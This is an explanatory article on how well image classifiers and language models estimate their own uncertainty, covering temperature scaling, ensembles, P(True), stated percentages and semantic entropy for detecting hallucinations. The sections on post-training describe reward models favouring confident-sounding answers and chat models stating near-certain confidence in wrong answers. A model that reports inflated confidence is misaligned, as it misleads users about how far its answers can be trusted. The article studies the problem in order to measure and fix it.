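A longer list indicates more uncertainty, but SIPTA, the Society for Imprecise Probabilities, cautions that a prediction region twice as large doesn't mean twice as much uncertainty.

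### When the pictures change

Rudner and Toner describe a self-driving car that was trained on the roads of San Francisco and then encounters snow in Boston. Such a change, called a distribution shift, breaks the conformal guarantee, which assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the old ones. If half of the pictures in the previous example were foggy instead of a tenth, the lists would contain the right label only 66% of the time. Developers often can't detect that the assumption has failed, and it tends to fail in the situations where they most need a warning.

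Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how the other methods perform under a shift. They trained networks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of small photographs, then altered the test images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortion increased.

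Temperature scaling kept the ECE low when the distortion was slight but not when it was strong. A single temperature corrects only one gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on clear pictures, and a temperature brings its average confidence to 90% too. If blur then reduces accuracy to 60% but average confidence only to 80%, the classifier is overconfident again. Its developers may have no labelled blurry pictures that they could use to choose a higher temperature.

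Temperature scaling was still much better than no correction, but dropout and ensembles tended to outperform it, and ensembles had the lowest ECE under strong distortion. Ovadia and colleagues used ensembles of ten networks and found that five would have given most of the benefit. They also tested single networks with twice as many filters (the units that detect visual features) and saw no improvement under moderate or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage doesn't seem to come simply from having more weights.

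No method was best in every test. Variational inference was the least accurate method on normal handwritten digits, but it had by far the best Brier score when the digits were strongly rotated or shifted. Most methods produced confident predictions when the digit classifiers were given letters, although no prediction could be right. When networks trained on photographs were given house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy.

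Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2026), in *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*, write that the lack of reliable uncertainty estimates under distribution shift is a major obstacle to using deep networks. They warn that corrections added after training can inherit misplaced confidence, and propose attaching a second model that explicitly learns when to be uncertain. Rudner and Toner point out that no set of training examples can cover every kind of unfamiliar input, which limits what a model can gain from being trained to give low confidence on certain inputs. A medical classifier trained to give low confidence on blurred scans may still give wrong answers with high confidence on scans from another hospital's equipment.

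### Practising on random noise

Most of these methods treat overconfidence as a product of training. *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (Cheon and Paik, 2026) traces it to the random weights that developers normally give a network before training begins. An untrained network choosing among ten labels should give each a probability of about 10%, but random weights can make it strongly favour one label.

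Cheon and Paik's preprint, *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* (2024), describes a remedy for overconfidence: a short warm-up before the real training. The network receives images of random noise, each with a random label, and both are redrawn at every step. Because the labels are unrelated to the images, the log loss is lowest when the network gives every label the same probability, which brings its confidence down to chance. The network then trains on real pictures in the usual way.

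The idea comes from brain development. Before birth, neurons in the developing visual system are active without input from the outside world, and this activity helps shape their connections. Cheon and Paik suggest that the brain might use this activity to learn what it is like not to know before it learns anything else. However, their experiments were on artificial networks, so their results don't show that prenatal activity calibrates an animal's confidence. Prenatal activity also includes waves and local synchrony, which independent random pixels lack.

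The networks in the preprint were small by current standards, with two to six layers and 256 units in each hidden layer. They were trained on 500 to 32,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 to sort them into ten categories. Without the warm-up, they were overconfident in most conditions, especially when deep networks had few training pictures. The warm-up reduced the ECE at every depth and amount of data tested, and helped most where overconfidence was worst. In ten six-layer networks trained on 4,000 pictures, the remaining difference between average confidence and accuracy was not statistically significant.

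The warm-up also made the networks more accurate, so better calibration might have been a side effect of better learning. To check this, Cheon and Paik compared networks at points in training where their accuracy was equal, and those with the warm-up still had a lower ECE. They also showed the trained networks pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten categories. Networks with the warm-up were less confident about these pictures, and their confidence better separated unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones, as measured by AUROC.

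These results show that starting weights can affect calibration, but not that they are the main cause of overconfidence in general. In the network Guo and colleagues followed, the probabilities got worse late in training. The preprint doesn't compare the warm-up with temperature scaling or ensembles, so it is unclear whether the warm-up would work better than those methods or help when combined with them.

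KAIST's *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, the press release for the 2026 article, suggests that overconfidence from random starting weights can lead to hallucinations in generative AI. It mentions no experiment on a language model, and the preprint reports none. Cheon and Paik expect the method to work for any network that produces probabilities, but acknowledge that they used simple tasks and small networks, partly because training a single large language model can cost millions of dollars.

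## Asking a language model how sure it is

An image classifier gives one probability for each label, but researchers can measure a language model's confidence in an answer in at least three ways. They can use the probability the model assigns to the answer's letter in a multiple-choice test, the probability it assigns to "true" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true, or a percentage it writes. These measures often give different results.

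### Three readings of one answer

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses the question of who was the first president of the United States to explain the two methods that rely on token probabilities.

To measure confidence with a multiple-choice question, the researcher lists the options (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson, and ends the prompt with "Answer:". The researcher then reads the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next token, so the model doesn't have to write anything. If (B) gets 96%, (A) and (C) get 1% each and other tokens share the rest, the confidence in Washington is (B)'s share of the three options' total, 0.96/0.98, or about 98%.

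The method called P(True) also works when the model answers in its own words. After the model answers, a new prompt repeats the question, presents the model's answer (for example, "George Washington was the first president") as a proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The probability the model assigns to (A) is its confidence in the answer. Because a single letter stands for "true", this probability isn't split among the many ways to word the same answer.

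A prompt can ask a language model for an answer and the percentage chance that it is right, and the model might write "George Washington, 95%". The model generates that number the same way it generates any other text. It may have given the token "95" a probability of 40% and "90" a probability of 35%, but neither figure is its confidence that the answer is Washington. A model could learn from its training text which percentages sound natural without learning how often its own answers are right. But anyone can ask a chatbot for a percentage, even if the company that runs it doesn't let outsiders see token probabilities, as many don't.

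### Calibration before post-training

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tested four models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Except in one brief experiment, they used models that had not been through post-training. The largest model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Larger models were better calibrated, and including five solved examples in the prompt improved calibration further.

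This result depended on the model seeing all the options and answering with a letter. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped. The largest model chose that option too rarely, even when given twenty solved examples. A model can normally answer by comparing the options with each other, but "none of the above" requires it to judge each one on its own, which is closer to judging whether it knows the answer.

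P(True) tests that ability more directly. When the proposed answers came from existing tests, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Its own answers were harder to judge. Without solved examples, P(True) mostly stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so P(True) already contained much of the information that separated right from wrong answers, but on a bad scale. Showing the model five of its answers to the same question before it judged one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer code. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

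Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. This makes sense if a model's errors are mostly answers it also rates as plausible. A student checking her own exam has the same trouble, since whatever misled her the first time can mislead her again.

Later models gave much better probabilities on some tests. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

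### What post-training does to the probabilities

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains why next-token training tends to produce calibrated models. If a model were overconfident, shrinking all its high probabilities by a small factor would bring them closer to the true frequencies and lower the log loss. A large network can easily learn this adjustment, so training should already have made it. The argument does not guarantee a low ECE, because it limits the error only at a single threshold between high and low probabilities.

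Image classifiers minimize the same kind of loss as language models but still become overconfident, probably because they train on the same pictures many times. A language model trains on most of its text only once or a few times, so its loss in training stays close to its loss on new text.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that training on rewards encourages a model to put its probability on the answers people prefer, instead of matching how often each answer occurs. Suppose that for a certain kind of question the right answer is A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two cases. The log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. But if training gives one point for each right answer, a model that draws its answers with those probabilities averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, while one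 that always picks A averages 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

The best-known evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

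Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar change in a brief experiment with a post-trained model. The model looked very poorly calibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three different tests. Post-training had therefore mainly pushed its probabilities too far toward 0 and 1, much as training does in an image classifier. The team warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

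*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) suggests that the type of post-training matters. It compared three versions of Mistral 7B: one trained only to predict the next token, one also trained to imitate example answers, and one further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. This fits the explanation based on rewards, because imitation uses the same kind of loss as next-token training, but the comparison covers only one family of models. The paper measured calibration by how a model's probability was spread over answers with different meanings, and by that measure even base models with a billion parameters or fewer did well. The benefit of size that Kadavath and colleagues found may therefore depend on the test.

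Some chat models report complete certainty so often that rescaling can't separate many of their right answers from their wrong ones. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini returned a probability of exactly 1 on 45.7% of questions in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The larger GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. A correction fitted to past answers reduced GPT-4o's ECE to 4.8% or less on every benchmark tested. But answers that started with a probability of 1 all get the same corrected probability, so it can't be used to choose which of them to check.

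### Do reward models favour confident answers?

Post-training could inflate stated percentages in another way. Developers often train a reward model, a second network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers that sound sure, the language model will learn to sound sure.

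Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this with pairs of identical answers. They added a confidence rating of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. As expected, language models trained with human feedback mostly gave high confidence ratings on a test of common sense, while versions from before that training used more of the scale.

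A further experiment makes it more likely that the reward model affects calibration. Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to favour high confidence only on good answers. Language models trained with it were better calibrated than control models trained on the same prompts with the ordinary reward model.

However, rewards for high confidence scores can't fully explain why calibration got worse, because it also got worse in the standard training run, where the researchers added no instruction to state a score. Perhaps the reward favours confident wording in general, and this carries over to percentages when someone later asks for them. That would fit with how human raters tend to mark down expressions of doubt.

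### The dispute over stated percentages

Even if post-training distorts a model's probabilities, its stated percentages might still be useful. Tian and colleagues tested five chat models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, on about 2,800 questions from a trivia quiz, science exams and TruthfulQA. The table gives the ECE for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.

| Reading | Trivia | Science | TruthfulQA |
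|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten answers that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated probability, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated probability, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Stated probabilities were better calibrated on all three sets. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each produced the largest gains on the science questions and TruthfulQA. People also become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives.

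Tian and colleagues could not read token probabilities from most of these models, which weakens the comparison. Instead, they asked each question ten times and used the share of answers that agreed. That share can only change in steps of 10 percentage points, although taking twenty samples did not meaningfully improve ChatGPT's results. The advantage of stated probabilities also varied between models. Claude 1's single stated probability had a higher ECE than its sampled share on science questions and on TruthfulQA. After temperature scaling was applied to both, GPT-4's sampled share had a slightly better Brier score on the trivia quiz than its stated probabilities.

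Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* They asked five models to answer eight sets of questions, on subjects including arithmetic, law and business ethics, and to give their confidence as a percentage. Most of the percentages were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, which resembles the way people write about confidence. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 18% and an AUROC of 0.63. GPT-3 had an ECE of 52% and an AUROC of 0.51, barely better than chance.

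The two sets of results are compatible. Tian and colleagues compared stated probabilities with another measure of the same model's confidence, and stated probabilities can be better calibrated than that measure but still poorly calibrated, as in the TruthfulQA column. Calibration error also depends on how difficult the questions are. A model that always states 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.05 on a quiz where it gets 85% right and 0.40 on an exam where it gets half right.

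Calibration and discrimination can also favour different measures of confidence. Steyvers and Peters conclude that token probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated percentages do. Xiong and colleagues found only a small gap, with AUROCs of, for example, 0.605 for token probabilities and 0.522 for stated percentages. However, a user who sees a single answer has no past results to use in correcting the stated percentage, and so depends on it being roughly right.

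### Reasoning before judging

Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that these models' stated confidence was better calibrated than that of ordinary chat models, and that it improved as the reasoning went on. Qwen3, which can run with its thinking mode on or off, was significantly better calibrated with it on, even though it reasoned step by step in both modes. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning. The benefit therefore seems to come from the reasoning itself and not only from special training.

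Other measurements are less favourable. Tian and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to reason step by step before giving a percentage, in an otherwise identical two-stage procedure, changed the ECE by about 0.02 or less. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such prompts lowered the ECE of a Llama 3.1 model in some tests and raised it in others. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also finds that reasoning can worsen the calibration of a model's probabilities over answers. It proposes that these probabilities are calibrated when the model can in effect predict its own spread of answers before it starts to write, which it can't do when the answer depends on a long calculation.

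The problem is not quite the same for stated percentages, because the model writes them after the reasoning and can take it into account. If the model tried two methods and got different totals, the conflict is in the text, but the probability of the final token may not reflect it. Once the reasoning has reached "so the total is 42", the model is almost certain to write the token "42" as its final answer, even if another attempt would have ended in 38.

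A lower ECE after reasoning also doesn't necessarily mean better self-assessment. When Xiong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work through school mathematics problems step by step, it got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064 because its accuracy had risen while its confidence stayed at 100%, so its stated confidence gave no hint of which answers were wrong. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* reports gains on all three of its measures in the experiment with slow-thinking examples, so higher accuracy alone is a less likely explanation there.

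A deeper objection is that a model that reasons about its answer may be solving the problem again rather than inspecting its own knowledge. Someone who checks that 17 × 24 is 408 by multiplying again becomes more confident in the answer, but learns nothing about how reliable her memory is. Kadavath and colleagues make a similar distinction about P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct. Correct here means consistent with what is generally accepted as true, regardless of whether the model produced the answer. They contrast this with training a model to predict, before it answers, whether it will succeed, which is closer to a question about the model itself.

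A model that inspected its own knowledge should have an advantage over an outsider who sees only the question and the answer. Steyvers and Peters call this privileged access and treat it as the mark of introspection in people. They cite work by Binder and colleagues in which language models predicted their own behaviour better than that of other models. Models tested with P(True) showed no such advantage, and judged the answers of smaller models more easily than their own. But the smaller models' answers may contain more obvious mistakes, so this result doesn't rule out privileged access. A fairer test would have two equally capable models judge both their own and each other's answers, and check whether each was better at judging its own.

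The distinction matters little to a user who wants to know whether a sum is right, since a second calculation is a good reason for confidence. It matters more for facts that reasoning can't recover, such as the birth date of an obscure painter. A model can generate plausible arguments about such a date and become more confident without gaining any evidence. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models make false statements with high confidence, and that faulty reflection can reinforce an error. They also report that researchers still disagree about whether language models can judge their own confidence effectively. Most of the measurements above come from models that newer ones have replaced, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

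### What readers infer from the wording

Users judge how much to trust an answer by its wording, and few ask for a percentage. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared these judgments with the confidence implied by the model's own probabilities, using multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

It defines the calibration gap as the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's. If the model assigns its answer a 60% chance of being right and a reader thinks the chance is 85%, the gap is 25 points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader who trusts every fluent answer equally has an AUROC of 0.5, even if the model assigned lower probabilities to many of the wrong answers.

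People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's confidence, and both gaps narrowed. Part of the problem, then, was that the default explanations left out useful information that was present in the network. Steyvers and Peters suspect that people who know little about a subject are especially easily swayed by long answers or a lack of hedges, because they are worse at judging expertise.

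Phrases that express doubt can also mislead if the model and the reader attach different probabilities to them. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a list of phrases ranging from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They converted each phrase into a probability using either a survey of what 123 people took it to mean or how often the model had been right when it used that phrase on other questions. For GPT-4 on the science questions, the ECE was 0.148 with the survey and 0.028 with the model's past accuracy. A reader who took the phrases in their ordinary sense would therefore have misjudged GPT-4's accuracy by much more than one who knew its record.

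## Comparing repeated answers to the same question

The confidence percentage a model states may only reflect how people usually write about confidence. Researchers can instead ask the model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. They need a way to recognise when differently worded answers mean the same thing.

### Two wordings of one fact

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example of why this is a poor measure of confidence. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. No wording has a probability above 0.5, but the model would name Paris 90% of the time. The entropy (the measure of spread used earlier for image classifiers) is 0.94 over the three wordings but only 0.33 over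 the two meanings. If the second answer had been "Rome", the model would have been unsure which city to name, and the entropy over meanings would also have been 0.94.

Length causes a similar problem. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 and a ten-token answer has 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Researchers often correct for this by averaging over the tokens, which gives 0.9 in both cases. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the correction assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is sometimes false. The correction also still treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as separate answers.

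### From ten samples to one number

Kuhn and colleagues' solution is semantic entropy, which measures the spread of meanings instead of wordings. It takes three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, drawing each answer at random according to the token probabilities.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Work out the probability of each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

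The first step depends on the sampling temperature, which works like the temperature that corrects image classifiers. Suppose a model would give one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. If each answer is a single token, halving the temperature changes the split to 69% and 31%. A temperature close to zero produces the first answer every time, so the samples would agree whatever the model's original probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues found that the temperature can significantly affect how well the method works.

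For the second step, a smaller language model checks whether one answer entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so they go in separate groups. The model is also given the question, because an answer like "Paris" isn't a complete claim without it. When Kuhn and colleagues compared the model's output with their own labels for 300 answers, it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

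In the third step, researchers can add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. When token probabilities aren't available, a simpler version uses each group's share of the samples, as in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). If p_c is the share of group c, the semantic entropy is −Σ p_c ln p_c.

Suppose that a model answers ten times when asked for the capital of Australia, and nine answers mean Canberra and one means Sydney. Asked where a little-known painter was born, it names Lyon four times, Dijon three times and Tours three times. If all ten answers to each question have different wordings, the entropy over wordings is ln 10, or 2.30, for both. Grouping by meaning separates them:

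| How ten samples divide | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All in one group | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 4, 3 and 3 | −0.4 ln 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 ln 0.3 | 1.09 |
| Ten groups of one | −10 × 0.1 ln 0.1 | 2.30 |

The score applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so a user who receives "Sydney" gets the same reassuring 0.33 as one who receives "Canberra". The share of samples that agree with the user's answer does differ, at 10% for Sydney and 90% for Canberra.

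A score can also be high because the question has many correct answers. If someone asks for the name of a French city, ten different answers may all be right.

### The 2024 tests

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested the method on a wider range of models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a similar but wrong one, KRAS G12D.

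The researchers tested six chat models: three sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon, and Mistral 7B. The questions came from five collections covering trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google searches and mathematical word problems. The models answered in sentences, and the researchers drew ten answers per question to compute the entropy. The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and collection.

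| Method | Source of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's judgment of its own answer, with solved examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Probabilities of exact wordings, corrected for length | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.687 |

The version of semantic entropy that only counts samples did about as well as the one that uses probabilities. Semantic entropy performed similarly across model families and sizes, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81. P(True) seemed to improve with size, so its disadvantage might be smaller in today's much larger models.

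Some of the remaining errors came from the grouping. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The checker put these in separate groups because the year doesn't entail the date, so the method wrongly flagged a correct answer. Whether the two answers should count as the same depends on what the user wants to know.

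Two versions of a longer text may differ only in which of many facts they mention, so Farquhar and colleagues checked each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 factual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they averaged the semantic entropy across the questions for each claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true, but it requires several extra answers for every claim.

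### One pass instead of ten

Also in 2024, Kossen, Han and colleagues tried to avoid that extra computation with semantic entropy probes. They computed the semantic entropy of many questions in the usual way, labelled each as high or low, and trained a probe to predict the label from a single pass through the network. Once trained, the probe needs no extra samples and can make a prediction even before the model writes the first word of its answer.

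The probes were somewhat less accurate than full sampling, but they transferred to new kinds of question better than probes trained directly on whether answers were right. The embedding regression in the table above was also trained on whether answers were right, and it performed worse when Farquhar and colleagues trained it on one collection of questions and tested it on another. Such probes may transfer less well because the internal signs of a right answer differ more between, say, trivia and arithmetic than the signs that a model's answers will vary.

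Repeated sampling compares only finished answers, so it can't show whether the network's internal activations contain information about its uncertainty. If a probe can predict how much the answers would vary from the activations in a single pass, they already contain that information, though the network may not use it.

### Answers that did not come up

Ten samples can easily miss an answer that the model would sometimes give. If an answer has a 5% chance of appearing in each sample, the probability that it never appears in ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the count-based version of semantic entropy is too low for this reason. They correct it by estimating how many meanings the model would produce in total.

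Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a small sample of animals. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the number of species seen only once. Suppose five answers, grouped by meaning, form groups of 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three of the five answers have a meaning that appeared only once, so the chance that the next answer will have a new meaning is about 3/5. The four observed groups therefore cover about 40% of the answers the model would give, and dividing 4 by 0.4 gives an estimate of ten meanings.

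In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) combine a refined version of this estimate with a second count based on how strongly the answers entail one another. They checked the combined estimate against the number of meanings in 100 samples. With five samples, it was off by 2.9 meanings on average, compared with 4.2 for counting only the observed groups.

Counting meanings more accurately only sometimes improved error detection. With five samples per question, the method that estimates unseen answers had an average AUROC of 0.694, compared with 0.671 for a simpler entropy score. With ten samples, the simpler score was ahead, at 0.705 to 0.694, even though its count of meanings was still less accurate. Estimating unseen answers therefore seems most useful when a company can draw only a few samples per question.

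Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs*, address a different weakness, which is that the probabilities used to compute semantic entropy may be unstable. Their method uses mathematics from quantum physics but runs on an ordinary workstation. It turns the probabilities of the sampled answers into a smooth curve, treats the curve as a quantum wave function, and calculates how much it would shift if the system behind it changed slightly. Where the shift is large, the method moves an answer's probability towards 0.5, which expresses the most doubt about whether the model would give that answer. It leaves stable probabilities almost unchanged. It then groups the answers by meaning and computes a slightly different entropy, −ln Σ p_c², which would be 0.20 for the 9 to 1 split and 1.08 for the 4, 3 and 3 split.

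Vipulanandan and colleagues tested the method in 116 experiments on four collections of questions, with models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. It had a higher AUROC than ordinary semantic entropy and the other methods in most head-to-head comparisons. This was also true when they stored the models' weights at reduced precision. These win rates don't measure how large the advantage was. The method also needs token probabilities, and the researchers acknowledge that larger models might behave differently.

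The paper's worked example gives some reason for caution. A model answered the question "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" ten times, naming Saudi Arabia five times and Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each. The model's probability for "Saudi Arabia" was 0.58, but the calculation gives that answer a share of 89% because it adds the probability once for each of the five samples. Counting each distinct answer once would give 61%, while the adjustment for instability lowers the share only to 86%. Ordinary semantic entropy also counts repeated answers in this example, so the comparison between the methods is still fair, but both scores understate how much the answers varied. The question is also a poor test of hallucination, since Kuwait and Qatar are defensible answers.

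News reports in autumn 2026 described the Miami work as a way to teach AI to say "I don't know". Finance.ua's *Ученые разработали метод, который может научить ИИ говорить «я не знаю»*, relaying a Tech Xplore article, adds that the team estimates the probability of answers the model could have given but did not. The main text of the January paper does not describe this estimate, so it may come from later work.

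### When every sample is wrong

Semantic entropy measures how consistent a model's answers are in meaning, so taking more samples can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten answers, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if it named Canberra every time.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help when a model has learned a common misconception from its training text or makes a systematic mistake in reasoning. Such errors can hold down the AUROC even if the method catches every confabulation. For example, a model might get 70 of 100 questions right and never vary its answers to them, while 18 of its 30 errors vary between samples and 12 do not. The 18 all have higher entropy than the right answers, but the other 12 have the same entropy as the right answers, so the AUROC is (18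 × 1 + 12 × 0.5) / 30 = 0.8. The measured 0.790 doesn't imply this mix, because models also vary their answers to questions they usually get right.

The usefulness of comparing answers therefore depends on how often models repeat the same error. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations, which are errors that vary between answers, must be a major type of error, because semantic entropy beat embedding regression, which can in principle also detect consistent errors. But embedding regression may have lost because it was a weak detector. A survey by Liu and colleagues cites work by Simhi and colleagues that found high-certainty hallucinations across models and tasks.

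Post-training could make the problem worse by pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1, which makes samples vary less whether or not the answer is right. When a model gives an answer a probability of exactly 1, as GPT-4o Mini often did, further samples will almost always repeat it. A model trained to match its stated confidence to its consistency would also state high confidence in the errors it makes consistently.

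*Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes a remedy that uses information the probabilities leave out. It groups answers by meaning in the same way, but calculates its score from the logits, the scores before softmax. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 14, 12 and 11, because only the differences between them matter. If the overall level of the logits tends to be higher when a model has seen a fact often, it could help distinguish a well-founded "Canberra" from an equally consistent but wrong "Sydney". However, training does not directly encourage this pattern, since the log loss is also the same for both sets of logits, so any link between the level and knowledge would have to be a by-product.

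Another remedy uses information from outside the model. MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* describes a measure called total uncertainty. This is the sum of a standard measure of aleatoric uncertainty and an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which concerns how far the model is from an ideal one. In tests on ten tasks, including translation, summarisation and mathematical reasoning, total uncertainty identified unreliable answers better than either part alone. The epistemic part can flag confident errors that the aleatoric part misses.

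Another model's answers could provide such outside evidence, much as disagreement among separately trained networks can reveal uncertainty that a single image classifier doesn't show. If one model always says Sydney and another always says Canberra, each has a semantic entropy of zero, but at least one must be wrong. Like an ensemble, this comparison can't detect a mistake that all the models have learned.

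### People trust the popular answer

People's confidence has a similar weakness. The psychologist Asher Koriat asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and had them rate their confidence in each choice. People who chose the more popular answer to a question were more confident than those who chose the other one, even when the popular answer was wrong. Confidence seemed to be a good guide to accuracy on ordinary quizzes because the popular answer is usually right.

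Koriat explains this with his self-consistency model. When someone considers a question, a few thoughts come to mind from a large pool that people mostly share. For the capital of Australia, these might include Sydney's fame, its size and a vague memory of a parliament building in Canberra. The person chooses the answer that most of these thoughts support, and is more confident the more the thoughts agree.

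This can make people who are wrong more confident than people who are right. Suppose that 70% of the thoughts in the pool favour Sydney and that each person draws three at random. About 78% of people will then choose Sydney. All three thoughts agree for 44% of those people, but for only 13% of the people who correctly choose Canberra.

Koriat's model also predicts how confident people will be when they answer the same question repeatedly. In his experiments, which included perceptual judgments, people were more confident when they gave their most frequent answer than when they gave a less frequent one. Sampling a language model repeatedly is more like these experiments than like a single quiz, though people may remember their earlier answers, while a model can start afresh each time. In Koriat's account, a person's confidence comes from agreement among thoughts during a single decision. By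 contrast, software calculates semantic entropy by comparing finished answers, and the language model doesn't normally receive the result.

Koriat also tested whether a second opinion helps by pairing people's answers after the fact and taking the more confident person's answer to each question. On questions that most people got right, this was more accurate than the better member of the pair. On questions that most people got wrong, it did worse than the individuals, and taking the less confident person's answer would have been better. Two people who have heard much more about Sydney than Canberra may both name Sydney as Australia's capital, and two language models that have learned from much the same text may also share a mistake.

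## Familiar names and the feeling of knowing in people and in Claude

People often feel that they know something they can't recall, such as the name of an actor whose face they recognise. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. It arises before the person has an answer, so unlike semantic entropy, it can't come from comparing finished answers.

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) tested whether the feeling is accurate. People tried to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't recall an answer, they judged whether they would recognise it, and then they took a multiple-choice test. Someone who can't name the largest planet in the solar system, for example, may still pick Jupiter from a list. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the feeling was a fairly good guide to which answers people would recognise. Koriat (1993), reviewing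 later studies, describes the feeling's predictions as better than chance but far from perfect.

One explanation is that the brain checks whether an answer is in memory before trying to retrieve it. Hart's results fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the brain judges only how familiar the question is. People usually know more about topics they have met often, so familiarity alone could predict better than chance whether they will recognize the answer.

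### Familiar numbers in a new problem

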